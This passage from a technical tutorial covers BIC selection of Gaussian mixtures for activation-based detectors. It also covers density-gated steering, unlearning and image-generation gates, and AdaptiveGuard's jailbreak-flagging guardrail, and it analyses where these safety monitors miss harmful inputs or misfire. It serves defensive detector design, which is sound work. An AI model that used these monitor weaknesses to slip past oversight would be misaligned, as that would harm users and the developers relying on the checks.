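To see what 0.87 nats means, consider two equally large clusters with the same shape whose centres lie Δ standard deviations apart. If they barely overlap, two components gain about ½ log(1 + Δ²/4) − log 2 nats per example over one Gaussian. The log 2 is the information needed to specify which cluster an example belongs to. If we ignore any gain from fitting noise, the centres must be about 9.4 standard deviations apart before BIC favours a second full-covariance component, and about 4.9 apart for a diagonal one. Two clusters 7 standard deviations apart would be clearly visible in a plot along the right direction, but BIC with full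 covariances would probably merge them.

AIC has a corrected form for small samples, which adds 2*P*(*P* + 1)/(*n* − *P* − 1). The correction is large for two full components in 10 dimensions, which have 131 parameters, when there are only 200 examples. It raises the log-likelihood gain needed to choose two components over one from 0.33 to 1.44 nats per example, so the corrected AIC is stricter than BIC here.

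With real activations, the covariance type alone can determine how many components BIC chooses. For 165,000 activations of 4,096 entries each, a second full-covariance component must raise the log-likelihood by 306 nats per activation, whereas a diagonal one must raise it by 0.30. Clusters that differ only in position cannot come close to a gain of 306 nats, because the gain grows only with the logarithm of the distance between them. If BIC chooses one full-covariance component in that space, that is not evidence that the activations form a single cluster.

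Developers can avoid most of this problem by reducing the dimension first. One of Ting's tutorials does so for simulated spectra of quasars, which are bright galactic nuclei. Each spectrum has thousands of wavelengths, so even a single Gaussian component would need more parameters than there are spectra. The tutorial instead fits the mixture to a few principal components and uses BIC to choose the number of Gaussians.

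The formula also assumes independent examples. If a developer fits the mixture to every token of 200 prompts with 100 tokens each, the nominal *n* rises from 200 to 20,000, and the penalty for a full-covariance component in 10 dimensions falls from 0.87 to 0.016 nats per activation. But tokens from the same prompt resemble each other, so the data contain far less information than 20,000 independent draws. The mixture with the best BIC may then include components that describe individual prompts.

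### Two obvious clusters that BIC misses

The clusters at −3 and 3 from the earlier example each have a standard deviation of 0.5, so their centers are 12 standard deviations apart. Suppose a developer fits diagonal covariances to only 20 examples, ten from each cluster, and each example also has other entries that contain only noise.

In the informative dimension, adding a second component raises the total log-likelihood by 22.2 nats. The second component has 2*d* + 1 parameters, and with 20 examples the BIC penalty for each is ½ log 20, or 1.50 nats. The total penalty is 4.5 nats in one dimension, well below the gain, and each noise dimension adds another 3.0. It reaches 19.5 nats at six dimensions and 22.5 at seven, where it exceeds the gain and BIC chooses one component.

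That count leaves out how much the second component raises the log-likelihood by fitting noise. In large samples, a useless parameter raises the log-likelihood by about half a nat on average. Each noise dimension adds two such parameters, so the gain is about one nat per dimension, which moves the switch to 10 dimensions. An exact calculation for two groups of ten gives 1.16 nats per noise dimension and puts the switch at 11.

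Adding noise dimensions increases BIC's penalty for the mixture, but it also makes the mixture worse at predicting new examples. With ten examples per cluster, each component's means and variances are poor estimates, and the errors add up over the dimensions. In leave-one-out cross-validation, a single Gaussian starts to give held-out examples a higher average log-density than the mixture at about eight dimensions. Between eight and ten dimensions, BIC still chooses the mixture, although a single Gaussian would on average predict new examples better.

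The better remedy is to estimate fewer parameters. If the two components share one set of variances, the second adds only *d* + 1 parameters, and both BIC and the leave-one-out comparison keep two components up to about 22 dimensions. Projecting the examples onto a few directions first also helps, provided the projection preserves the informative direction.

### Why the derivation fails for mixtures

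The Laplace approximation assumes that the likelihood has one sharp peak in parameter space, but a mixture with a spare component has no such peak. Suppose the data come from one Gaussian and the developer fits two. The spare component can have zero weight and any mean, or both components can have the same mean and any weights. All these settings describe the same density, so the likelihood has flat ridges. The matrix *A* has no inverse there, so step 2 of the derivation fails.

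Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, tested BIC's penalty in a simulation. They used a mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1, which has three free parameters, and computed its marginal likelihood by averaging over ten million draws from the prior. BIC implies that twice the log ratio of this marginal likelihood to the likelihood under the true distribution should fall by 3 for each unit increase in log *n*. It fell by 2.98 on data from two well-separated Gaussians, but by only 1.62 on data from a single Gaussian, close to the 1.5 that the correct theory predicts.

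A single Gaussian with an unknown mean has a penalty of 1 on the same scale. The correct penalty for an unnecessary second component is therefore 0.5, but BIC adds 2. This excess penalty is one reason BIC tends to choose too few components when the data come from a mixture and the sample is small.

Drton and Plummer's singular BIC replaces *P*/2 with a smaller coefficient that depends on the true number of components. Since this number is unknown, they average over the possibilities, giving more weight to those that the data support. In simulations with four binomial components and samples of 50, 200 and 500, the singular BIC found all four at smaller sample sizes than ordinary BIC did. For Gaussian mixtures with unknown variances, they used an upper bound on the coefficient. On a standard galaxy dataset, this version gave larger mixtures more probability than BIC did, which agreed better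 with a full Bayesian calculation.

The singular BIC suits large samples in few dimensions. In one dimension, the upper bound includes a penalty for a spare Gaussian's weight but not for its mean and variance. By the same reasoning, the penalty in 10 dimensions would cover one parameter instead of 66, and would be 2.6 nats with 200 examples. A useless component typically raises the log-likelihood by more than 30 nats in that setting by fitting noise, so the singular BIC would probably select a model that includes it.

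Keribin proved in 2000 that ordinary BIC chooses the true number of components with probability approaching one as *n* grows, provided that the data come from a finite mixture and the number of components considered has an upper limit. The proof requires strong conditions, which are a lower bound on the variances for Gaussians and, more generally, up to five derivatives of the component density, all with finite third moments.

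Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models*, showed that much weaker conditions are enough if the penalty is slightly larger. They multiply it by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the number of examples. In one version the factor is 1 up to 3.8 million examples, so with less data it makes the same choice as ordinary BIC. Their proof does not need derivatives, and it covers components with sharp corners or heavy tails.

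Neither proof establishes how many examples are enough. The 20 examples in the previous section come from a mixture of two Gaussians that satisfies the conditions, but BIC still chooses one component when there are enough noise dimensions.

### Extra components for tails and skew

Real activations are unlikely to follow any finite Gaussian mixture exactly. Nguyen and Nguyen prove that in this case BIC eventually selects a *K* whose best-fitting mixture is as close to the true distribution as that of any other candidate *K*. More Gaussians can nearly always approximate an irregular shape more closely, so with enough data BIC tends to select the largest candidate *K*. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, describe this tendency as marked on real data.

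Drton and Plummer's account of BIC choosing too few components is consistent with this, because it applies to small samples from a true mixture. BIC chooses more components than there are clusters when a large sample comes from some other distribution. A developer with a large collection of activations is more likely to get too many components than too few, unless full covariances in many dimensions make BIC's penalty for each component too large.

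Heavy tails alone can make BIC add components. The Laplace distribution, for example, has one symmetric peak and more extreme values than a Gaussian. Two Gaussians with the same centre, one narrow and one wide, fit it better than a single Gaussian by at least 0.065 nats per example. In one dimension, BIC selects the second component once there are a little over 100 examples. It needed about ten times as many to separate the two sources whose centres were 2 standard deviations apart. The number of components BIC chooses is therefore a poor count of the kinds of input in the data.

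Celeux and colleagues show what the extra components can look like. They fitted three Gaussians and then four to measurements of enzyme activity, using two different priors for the weights. With one prior, the four-component fit split a skewed cluster into two overlapping pieces with weights of 0.38 and 0.23. With the other, it added a component of weight 0.012 that covered the largest observations. All the fitted densities were similar, but the four components had quite different meanings in the two fits.

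Such components can be useful in a detector because a wide component that covers the tails keeps the detector from flagging ordinary but extreme activations. They become misleading only when a developer treats each component as a type of harm or gives each one its own intervention.

### Dependence on the variance floor

BIC uses the maximised likelihood, which the variance floor can determine. If a second diagonal component collapses onto a single example in a dataset of 200 examples, with 10 dimensions and variances near 1, the log-likelihood rises by about 68 nats under scikit-learn's default floor of 10⁻⁶. The BIC penalty for a diagonal component is 56 nats, so adding the collapsed component improves the BIC, and adding further collapsed components would improve it in the same way. Raising the floor to 10⁻⁴ cuts the gain to about 45 nats, which is less than the penalty, so adding the component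 makes the BIC worse.

Even with full covariances, BIC can still favor adding a component that fits only a few examples. Five examples in 10 dimensions have no variance in six directions. With a variance floor of 10⁻⁶, a component fitted to those five examples raises the log-likelihood by more than its BIC penalty of 175 nats.

With 165,000 activations of 4,096 entries, the BIC penalty for adding a diagonal component is about 49,000 nats. This exceeds the log-likelihood gain of about 30,000 nats from a component that collapses onto a single activation. But a component that collapses onto two identical activations, such as those from one repeated prompt, gains about 60,000 nats, so BIC would favor adding it. With only 100 activations, the penalty is about 19,000 nats, so BIC would favor adding a component that collapses onto even a single activation.

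Step 2 of the procedure therefore discards collapsed runs before comparing BIC values. The developer can also repeat the selection with a floor ten times higher to check whether the chosen *K* depends on the floor.

### Fitting a density is not the same as detecting

BIC rewards a high average log-density on the fitting set, but a detector's performance depends on how it ranks anomalies against the least typical ordinary inputs. A component can greatly affect that ranking and yet may hardly change the average.

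Suppose 2,000 harmless activations have 10 dimensions, and 20 of them belong to a rare but legitimate use, centred 5 standard deviations from the rest along one dimension. Adding a second full-covariance component would raise the log-likelihood by about 150 nats, partly by fitting noise, but the BIC penalty for it is 251 nats, so BIC selects one Gaussian. With the chi-square cut-off for a 5% false-positive rate, the detector then flags about 90% of the rare group. The overall false-positive rate rises by less than one percentage point, so a developer who looks only at that rate would not notice. With diagonal covariances, the penalty is 80 nats and BIC includes the second component.

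The same component would be harmful if the 20 activations were attacks included in the fitting set by mistake, because the detector would learn to accept them. The likelihood doesn't show which case applies, so the developer has to read the examples in each small component.

In theory, finding the true number of components also conflicts with estimating the density well. For a simple family of Gaussian mixtures, Nguyen and Nguyen show that a criterion similar to AIC keeps the worst-case error of the estimated density at the best achievable rate. Any criterion that reliably finds the true number of components, including BIC, has a worst-case error that exceeds the best achievable by a factor that grows with *n*. A developer who only needs a density therefore has no strong reason to insist on the true *K*.

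Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, used BIC to choose between 1 and 10 mixture components on seven public anomaly benchmarks with 3 to 64 features, none of which were neural activations. On a web traffic dataset, BIC dropped sharply from one component to two and only slightly after that, so the exact number of components beyond two was not critical. The mixture's AUROC on that dataset was 1.000.

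The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, was best on five of the seven benchmarks and tied with the mixture on the web traffic. The gap was largest on handwritten digits with 64 features, where the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.974 and the mixture 0.859. With thresholds set on the training scores for a 1% false-alarm rate, the mixture flagged 4.1% of ordinary digits and only 15% of the anomalies. Asadi's mixture had the best *K* according to BIC, but BIC does not measure whether a mixture is the right kind of detector.

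### Other ways to choose

Held-out likelihood is the most direct alternative to BIC. The developer fits a model for each *K* on part of the data, computes its average log-density on the rest and picks the *K* with the highest average, usually with cross-validation. This needs no parameter count, so it also works with shrinkage and variance floors, which make the model less flexible than its nominal number of parameters suggests. It also penalises collapsed components, because new activations rarely land on them. This penalty can fail if near-duplicates fall on both sides of the split, so all the activations from one prompt, and all the prompts from one template, should stay on the same side. Like BIC, held-out likelihood measures how well the density fits the data overall, so it gives little weight to rare groups.

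The slope heuristic adjusts the penalty to the data. For large *K*, the log-likelihood usually rises linearly with the number of parameters *P*, because extra components no longer capture much structure. The developer estimates the slope κ of that line and picks the *K* that minimises −log *L̂* + 2κ*P*. Celeux and colleagues report that this tends to give smaller mixtures than BIC or even ICL. The method requires fitting mixtures well beyond the useful size, which may be impossible with few examples.

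A parametric bootstrap tests a mixture of *K* components against a larger one. The developer simulates many datasets from the fitted smaller mixture, fits both sizes to each, and checks whether the larger mixture improves the fit more on the real data than it usually does on the simulated data. This avoids the faulty large-sample theory but needs hundreds of extra fits.

Stability is a more useful criterion when the components themselves matter. The developer refits the mixture to random subsets of the activations and checks whether the same activations are grouped together each time. A component that appears in only a few refits is a poor basis for a separate intervention. Stability cannot be the only criterion, because a single Gaussian is perfectly stable and components that follow prompt templates may be stable too.

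A developer who has labelled anomalies can tune the number of components, *K*, for detection. This directly targets detection performance, but it ties the choice to known attacks and is noisy. With 20 harmful prompts, one additional detection changes the measured rate by five percentage points, which is often more than the difference between neighbouring values of *K*. The prompts used for tuning cannot also provide the final estimate of performance.

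A reasonable compromise is to use BIC or held-out likelihood to find a range of acceptable values of *K*, take the smallest, and use the labelled examples only to check for a serious failure. In low dimensions the BIC curve is often nearly flat around its minimum, so taking fewer components loses little.

### BIC in a hallucination detector

*Anatomy of a Lie* by Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) offers a favourable setting for BIC. It describes a detector for hallucinations in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement about the image. The detector fits a mixture to only three numbers per answer, so each extra component adds few parameters. If the covariances are full, a component adds 10 parameters, and with 1,000 examples it has to raise the log-likelihood by only 0.035 nats per example to improve BIC.

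The model first has to describe the image and then answer yes or no. From this output, the detector computes three measures:

- Perceptual entropy is high when the model wavers between factual words and words such as "probably" or "might" in its description.
- Inferential conflict compares the log-probability of the answer with and without the image, keeping the written description the same. A large difference means that the answer draws on the image in ways that the description does not explain.
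- Decision entropy measures how uncertain the model is between possible answers.

Xiong and colleagues collected examples with correct answers and removed lucky guesses, such as a "yes" that followed a description of the object as absent. They standardised the three measures and fitted a Gaussian mixture to them. They score a new answer by its negative log-density under the mixture, so unusual combinations of the measures count as likely hallucinations. The method needs correct answers to the questions but no hallucination labels.

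Xiong and colleagues tried 1 to 10 components for each of four models. BIC chose five for LLaVA-v1.6, eight for Qwen2-VL, and seven for both Idefics2 and DeepSeek-VL2. It did not choose the largest number tested for any model. Xiong and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' internal structure, but the shape of the entropy distributions may also explain them. Entropies cannot fall below zero, and confident answers cluster near zero, so the mixture may need several Gaussians to fit one skewed group. The ablations removed one measure at a time and did not vary the number of components, so it is unclear how much the mixture improves on a single Gaussian.

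The main test used the adversarial part of POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. MME covers a wider range of perception and reasoning tasks. The AUROCs for detecting hallucinations were:

| Model | Components | Mixture, POPE | Supervised probe, POPE | Mixture, MME | Supervised probe, MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 5 | 0.910 | 0.787 | 0.851 | 0.762 |
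| Idefics2 | 7 | 0.947 | 0.898 | 0.841 | 0.791 |
| Qwen2-VL | 8 | 0.776 | 0.762 | 0.723 | 0.741 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 7 | 0.798 | 0.715 | 0.768 | 0.710 |

The mixture beat the probe in seven of the eight comparisons, whereas probes beat density models in Chen and colleagues' tests on harmful prompts. But the two detectors here had different inputs: the probe was a linear classifier on the model's hidden state at one token, while the mixture used three purpose-built measures, one of which requires running the model again without the image. A classifier trained on the same three measures would show how much of the advantage comes from the mixture, but the paper does not include one.

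Combining the three measures raised the AUROC on Idefics2 to 0.947, from roughly 0.75 to 0.78 for each measure alone. The number of components had no obvious relation to performance. Idefics2 and DeepSeek-VL2 both had seven components, but their AUROCs on POPE differed by 0.149. In Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL2, many hallucinations had the same low entropies as correct answers and lay in the same dense regions, so no choice of *K* could separate the two.

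Xiong and colleagues also fitted the mixture to data containing up to 30% hallucinations. The AUROC on POPE stayed above 0.91 for Idefics2, whose ordinary answers form a very compact group. It fell noticeably for LLaVA-v1.6, because the hallucinations were widely scattered and the mixture spread out to cover them.

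## How does a density score decide whether to intervene?

A density score can also control a change to the model while it runs. One common change is activation steering. A developer averages the activations of examples with an unwanted property, subtracts that from the average of examples without it, and calls the difference *v*. During generation, the developer's code replaces the activation *h* at a chosen layer with

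*h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. Another common change is an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to remove a concept or some knowledge while the original weights stay fixed. A gate is a rule that decides from the current input whether to apply the steering or the adapter, and how strongly.

### What always-on steering damages

Without a gate, the same vector shifts the activation at every token of every response. The shift doesn't help when the response is a recipe or a sum, but it still pushes the activation away from the values that later layers normally receive.

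Steering can also overshoot on toxic text. Suppose one entry of the activation averages 1 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Steering with α = 2 subtracts 2. A value of 2 becomes 0, which is typical of harmless text. But a value of −0.5, already on the harmless side, becomes −2.5, which is lower than 99% of harmless values.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that several strong steering methods raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, but substantially lowered them on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Fereidouni and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they steered two small models, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B, away from toxic text. At the same level of toxicity, gated steering gave lower perplexity on Wikipedia sentences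 than always-on steering, meaning that the models predicted ordinary text better.

A gate does not always help. When Fereidouni and colleagues steered Qwen-3 strongly away from everyday concepts, one gated method left the model with a lower MMLU score than always-on steering did. At moderate strengths on the toxicity task, always-on steering slightly raised the model's MMLU score.

### Hard and soft gates

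With a gate, the steered activation is

*h* + α*g*(*x*)*v*

where *g* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a score *s*(*x*). A hard gate is a threshold τ on the score:

*g*(*x*) = 1 if *s*(*x*) > τ, and 0 otherwise

A soft gate changes gradually around the threshold:

*g*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(*x*) − τ)/*T*))

A soft gate applies half the intervention at the threshold. The temperature *T* sets the width of the transition, and the soft gate becomes a hard one as *T* shrinks towards zero.

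The soft gate equals the posterior probability that the concept is present when the score is the log-likelihood ratio, *T* is 1, and τ is minus the log of the prior odds. If the score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from the concept-present data, the gate is a support test, which checks whether the activation lies close to those data. A developer who wants both checks can multiply the two gates, so that the intervention requires an activation that favours the concept and lies close to examples of it.

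Soft gates prevent small changes in the score from causing abrupt changes in behaviour. However, a partial intervention may fail to remove a harmful output and still disturb a harmless one.

A gate can make one decision per prompt or a new one at every token. Token-level gates can respond when an answer turns harmful halfway through, but they have many more chances to open by mistake. If a gate had an independent 1% chance of opening by mistake at each token, it would do so at least once in about 87% of 200-token answers. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share would be lower.

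### What each error costs

If the gate fails to open on a harmful request, the model answers as it would have without the intervention. A false opening applies the intervention to an unrelated input. If always-on steering lowers accuracy on unrelated questions by 5 points and the gate opens on 4% of them, the average loss is about 0.2 points. The loss can still be concentrated in one group of questions. For example, questions from people defending their own computer systems resemble attacks and may account for most of the false openings.

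Suppose a missed opening costs *c*ₘ and a false one costs *c*ᶠ, and a share π of inputs contains the concept. Opening the gate has the lower expected cost when

log-likelihood ratio > log(*c*ᶠ/*c*ₘ) + log((1 − π)/π)

If one input in a thousand is harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, this again gives a threshold of 6.9 nats. If failing to intervene on a harmful input is a hundred times as bad as intervening on a harmless one, the threshold drops to 2.3 nats.

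This rule works only if the fitted densities are realistic. In thousands of dimensions, the fitted log ratio is often tens or hundreds of nats above or below zero, so moving the threshold by 5 nats changes few decisions. Developers therefore usually set the threshold from data.

### Gates on single neurons

Fereidouni and colleagues start from two existing gates that work on whole tokens. CAST is a hard gate that opens when the activation aligns with a chosen direction. DSAS is a soft gate that uses the output of a trained probe. Once either gate is open, it applies the whole steering vector. GAPS adds a separate decision for each neuron *d*, meaning each entry of the activation:

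*h*_d + α · *g*(*h*) · *m*_sep,d · *m*_post,d(*h*_d) · *v*_d

The separability filter *m*_sep is fixed in advance. It keeps a neuron only if its values separate the two groups of examples better than chance allows. For a neuron with no information, the AUROC has mean 0.5 and standard deviation

σ₀ = √((*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₀))

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of examples with and without the concept. GAPS keeps neurons whose AUROC lies more than 7σ₀ from 0.5 on either side. With 700 examples per group, that means below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 5,000 per group, as in the toxicity experiments, it means below 0.46 or above 0.54. With fewer than 34 per group, even a neuron that separated the examples perfectly would fail, so a developer with 20 transcripts of an attack would need a looser filter.

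At every token, the posterior gate *m*_post opens if the neuron's value has a higher density under the unwanted concept's Gaussian than under the other Gaussian. In the overshoot example, the gate would open for values above 0.5, so it would steer the value 2 and leave −0.5 unchanged.

However, single neurons carry little information. If both Gaussians have the same variance and there are 700 examples per group, the posterior gate for a neuron that barely passes the filter opens for 58% of concept-present values and 42% of concept-absent ones. With 5,000 examples per group, the figures for such a neuron are 53% and 47%. On unrelated text, the posterior gate would stay open for many neurons, and mainly the token gate prevents steering.

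Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior gate assumes equal priors, and suggest that a developer who expects mostly harmless text could lower the prior for the unwanted concept. But a lower prior could disable much of the method. With a prior of 1%, the gate for the weakest neurons in the 700-example setting would open only at values about 12 standard deviations from the harmless mean. A developer could put the prior into the token gate instead.

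Comparing the two Gaussians also doesn't test whether a value lies within the support of the data. Suppose harmless values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and toxic values have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The gate opens above 1.18, as intended, but it also opens below −1.85, because the toxic Gaussian is wider and so has the higher density in both tails. Below −1.85, steering subtracts from a value that was already too low.

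To compare the gates fairly, Fereidouni and colleagues tried a range of steering strengths for each method. They reported the lowest toxicity among the strengths that kept perplexity within 5% of the unsteered model's and the probability of correct MMLU answers within 3%. Each figure below is the percentage of 5,000 continuations that were toxic, with ten continuations for each of 500 prompts. The range gate, a simpler alternative, steers a neuron whenever its value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the unwanted concept's mean.

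| Gates in use | Gemma-3, CAST | Gemma-3, DSAS | Qwen-3, CAST | Qwen-3, DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.52 | 6.42 | 6.42 |
| Token gate only | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.56 | 4.06 |
| Token gate and separability filter | 2.78 | 2.06 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| Token gate and range gate | 4.52 | 3.80 | 2.52 | 2.60 |
| Token gate and posterior gate | 3.06 | 1.26 | 2.16 | 1.86 |
| Token gate, filter and posterior gate | 2.14 | 0.48 | 2.12 | 2.32 |

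The posterior gate beat the range gate in all four columns, and in four further comparisons on removing concepts such as "baby" and "church". With CAST on Gemma-3, for example, the posterior gate reduced the concept's frequency to 46% of its unsteered level, while the range gate reduced it to 62%. The range gate fails where the two groups overlap, because it steers values that fit the harmless group better.

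The lowest toxicity, 0.48%, is 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000, compared with 176 for the token gate alone. Fereidouni and colleagues chose the filter's threshold in this same setting, but every threshold they tried there gave between 0.40% and 0.70%, so the choice of threshold does not explain the gain. Smaller differences are less meaningful, such as the one between 2.16% and 2.12%, which is two continuations.

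### Scaling a neuron by its posterior

The posterior can also set how much of an activation to remove. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, call this attenuation via posterior probabilities. They multiply each neuron's value by

1 − *p*(concept | value)

if the value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the concept's mean, and leave it unchanged otherwise. A value with an 80% posterior shrinks to a fifth of its size. They estimate the densities from smoothed histograms instead of fitting Gaussians, and treat all concepts as equally likely beforehand.

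The 2.5-standard-deviation window is meant to exclude values with too few examples for a reliable density estimate, but it also makes the method miss some obvious cases. If a concept's values have mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and values from other text have mean 0 and the same standard deviation, the method removes nearly all of a value of 6.4 but none of a value of 6.6. If the concept's values are Gaussian, only about 1.2% of them fall outside the window.

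This attenuation raised perplexity less than any other method tested, including one that sets highly active neurons to zero, and was competitive at removing the concept. It worked better on sparse autoencoder features than on the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, probably because the features separated the concepts more clearly.

### Why a mixture needs a support gate

Gong and colleagues use a mixture in an image generator, where the intervention is an adapter of a type called LoRA. For a frozen weight matrix *W*, a standard LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*. Gaussian Core LoRA adds

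*g*(*z*) *B C*(*z*) *A*

where *z* is the prompt's averaged token features after reduction to a few principal components. A small network computes the matrix *C* from the responsibilities, so prompts near different components get different corrections. The support gate *g* decides how much of the correction to apply.

A two-dimensional example shows why the responsibilities cannot serve as the gate. Two components have equal weights and unit variances, and are centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0). One prompt lies at (0.5, 1) and an unrelated one at (0.5, 9).

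| Prompt | Squared distance to first component | Squared distance to second component | Responsibility of first component | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 13.25 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| (0.5, 9) | 81.25 | 93.25 | 0.998 | below 10⁻²⁷ |

Moving the prompt up adds 80 to both squared distances, which lowers the log density by 40 nats. The difference between the squared distances stays at 12, so the responsibilities don't change. Without a gate, the unrelated prompt would get the same correction as the one at (0.5, 1).

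The gate compares each squared distance with a radius τ_k for that component and uses the smallest ratio:

*r*(*z*) = min_k *D*²_k(*z*) / τ_k

*g*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − *r*(*z*))/0.2))

In the example, both radii are 5.99, which covers 95% of draws from a two-dimensional Gaussian. Gong and colleagues instead set the radius at the 95th percentile of the fitting prompts' distances, weighted by responsibility, or at the 90th for the two most compact concepts, hate and harassment.

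With this formula, the gate value for a typical draw from a component falls as the number of dimensions grows. With a 95% radius, it is about 0.92 in 10 dimensions but only about 0.73 in 100, because typical distances concentrate just inside the radius. Training can partly compensate by making the adapter's weights larger, but larger weights also increase the effect when the gate opens by mistake.

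The principal components may cause a more serious problem. Gong and colleagues compute them from the unwanted prompts alone, which preserves the directions along which those prompts differ. Features that all the violent prompts share vary little among them, so the projection may discard those features. A prompt for a peaceful scene with the same people and setting could then fall inside the support. To reduce this risk, they also train the adapter to leave the output unchanged on a harmless rewrite of each unwanted prompt.

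For each concept, the mixture was fitted to 1,000 prompts built from templates, with between three and five diagonal components selected by BIC. A classifier then checked 400 generated images per setting. The share it marked unsafe fell from 39.5% to 5.5% for violence and from 55.0% to 0.0% for sexual content. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text, fell from 28.6 to 27.4. The six other methods compared scored between 23.3 and 26.1.

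For violence, widening the support by raising the percentile lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions. At the 90th percentile, 6.8% of images were unsafe and the CLIP score was 27.9. With a radius that included every prompt used for fitting, the figures were 5.5% and 25.3. The 95th percentile already gave 5.5%, so most of the loss in CLIP score brought no extra safety. The difference in safety between the 90th and 95th percentiles is about five images out of 400, which could be chance.

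Dalili and colleagues similarly argue that, when steering a language model, an activation can align strongly with the unwanted direction and still lie far from every example used to choose that direction. Their support gate multiplies two weighted sums of similarities, one to the wanted examples and one to the unwanted examples, rather than using Gaussians. The product is small when the prompt is far from either group. They judge whether it is too small by comparing it with the products for a reference set of familiar prompts that the evaluation does not use.

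### An unlearning gate with few examples

O3, an earlier framework from Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024, *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*), uses a gate to make a language model withhold particular knowledge. It is designed to handle a series of removal requests without access to the data that the model should remember. An adapter is trained to give refusals or random answers to the unwanted questions, and a separate detector is trained to recognise those questions. A weight *w*(*x*), which depends on the detector, multiplies the adapter's contribution.

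The detector is a RoBERTa model, which they train further for each request. At every layer, they fit one Gaussian to the averaged activations of the unwanted questions. Because a Gaussian fitted to few or biased examples can be inaccurate, they add a second score, the highest cosine similarity between the new question and any single fitting example. The combined score at a layer is

*D*² − 1000 × (highest cosine similarity)

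where the factor of 1,000 puts the two parts on a similar scale. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a set of points, then combines the scores from all layers.

One test used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, with three requests to remove 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. These requests contained 640 questions in total, or about 40, 200 and 400. Gao and colleagues fit the Gaussians to 80% of each set, which leaves 32, 160 and 320 examples for a model whose activations have 1,024 entries. The AUROCs for separating the unwanted questions from questions about other invented authors, in per cent, were:

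| Fitting examples | Mahalanobis only | Cosine only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 32 | 90.3 | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| about 160 | 85.6 | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| about 320 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 93.0 |

The cosine score worked better on the two smaller sets, and the Mahalanobis distance worked better on the largest. This fits the explanation about few examples, although the three sets also differ in which authors they cover. Using both scores worked best on all three sets.

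With so few examples, following the published equations literally would give the support vector machine identical points. A pseudo-inverse gives every fitting example the same distance, as the earlier proof showed, and each one's highest cosine similarity is always 1 because it is compared with itself. Regularising the covariance and leaving each example out of its own comparison would avoid this.

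The final weight is

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−ζ(1 − |*p* − *p*′|))), with ζ = 10

To get *p* and *p*′, Gao and colleagues fit one Gaussian to the boundary distances of the fitting examples and another to those of the 20% held out, then mix the two equally. *p* is the mixture's cumulative probability at the new question's distance, and *p*′ is the cumulative probability at the mirror image of that distance around the median. A question at the median gets a weight of almost 1, and one unusually far above or below the median gets a weight near 0.5, the formula's minimum. Gao and colleagues recommend detaching the adapter when the weight is low, but the formula does not include a cut-off.

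With ζ = 1, every weight lies between 0.50 and 0.73, yet the results were almost the same as with ζ = 10. On science questions, the model correctly answered 17.0% of unseen questions from the unwanted subjects (14.0% with ζ = 10) and 91.1% of questions from other subjects (91.2% with ζ = 10). It is therefore unclear how much the soft weighting contributes.

They also tried a hard gate, which loads the adapter when a question's boundary distance falls within the range of the unwanted questions. With this gate, the model correctly answered 42.2% of the unseen unwanted questions and 38.0% of those used for training. The gate failing to open could explain the 42.2%, but it cannot easily explain the 38.0%, because the range includes every training question by construction.

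The whole system worked well on TOFU. After the third unlearning request, accuracy on unseen questions about the removed authors fell from 90.0% to 19.7%, while accuracy on the other invented authors fell from 85.8% to 84.9%. Forgetting was less complete on a set of dialogue requests, where the model still recognised 42.4% of the kinds of request it was supposed to forget.

Each request adds its own detector, and O3 uses the largest weight that any detector assigns, so false openings can accumulate. If each detector independently opened on 2% of unrelated questions, at least one of ten detectors would open on about 18% of them.

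### When an unfamiliar prompt triggers an update

*AdaptiveGuard* intervenes when a prompt falls outside the fitted distribution, rather than inside it. Its guardrail is a small GPT-2 model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. When a prompt is far from both class means, the system treats it as a possible new attack and trains the guardrail further on it, again with LoRA.

The researchers estimated the two means and the shared covariance from 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all under 100 characters. They had about 25 examples per activation dimension, far more than O3 had. They also trained the network on 17,176 known jailbreak prompts to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

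The thresholds tested were the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the fitting set's distances, and the 99th worked best on the test data. At the 99th, the detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreak prompts made with ten attack methods, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These percentages imply about 33 false flags among 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. The threshold would suggest 1%, but distances on the fitting set are usually smaller than on new prompts, and here the network had also trained on the fitting prompts.

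The test contained roughly as many jailbreaks as ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, the same error rates would produce about 36 false flags for every correct one. If the update labelled every flagged prompt unsafe, these false flags would also train the guardrail to block ordinary requests in future, whereas a false opening in GAPS affects only the current response.

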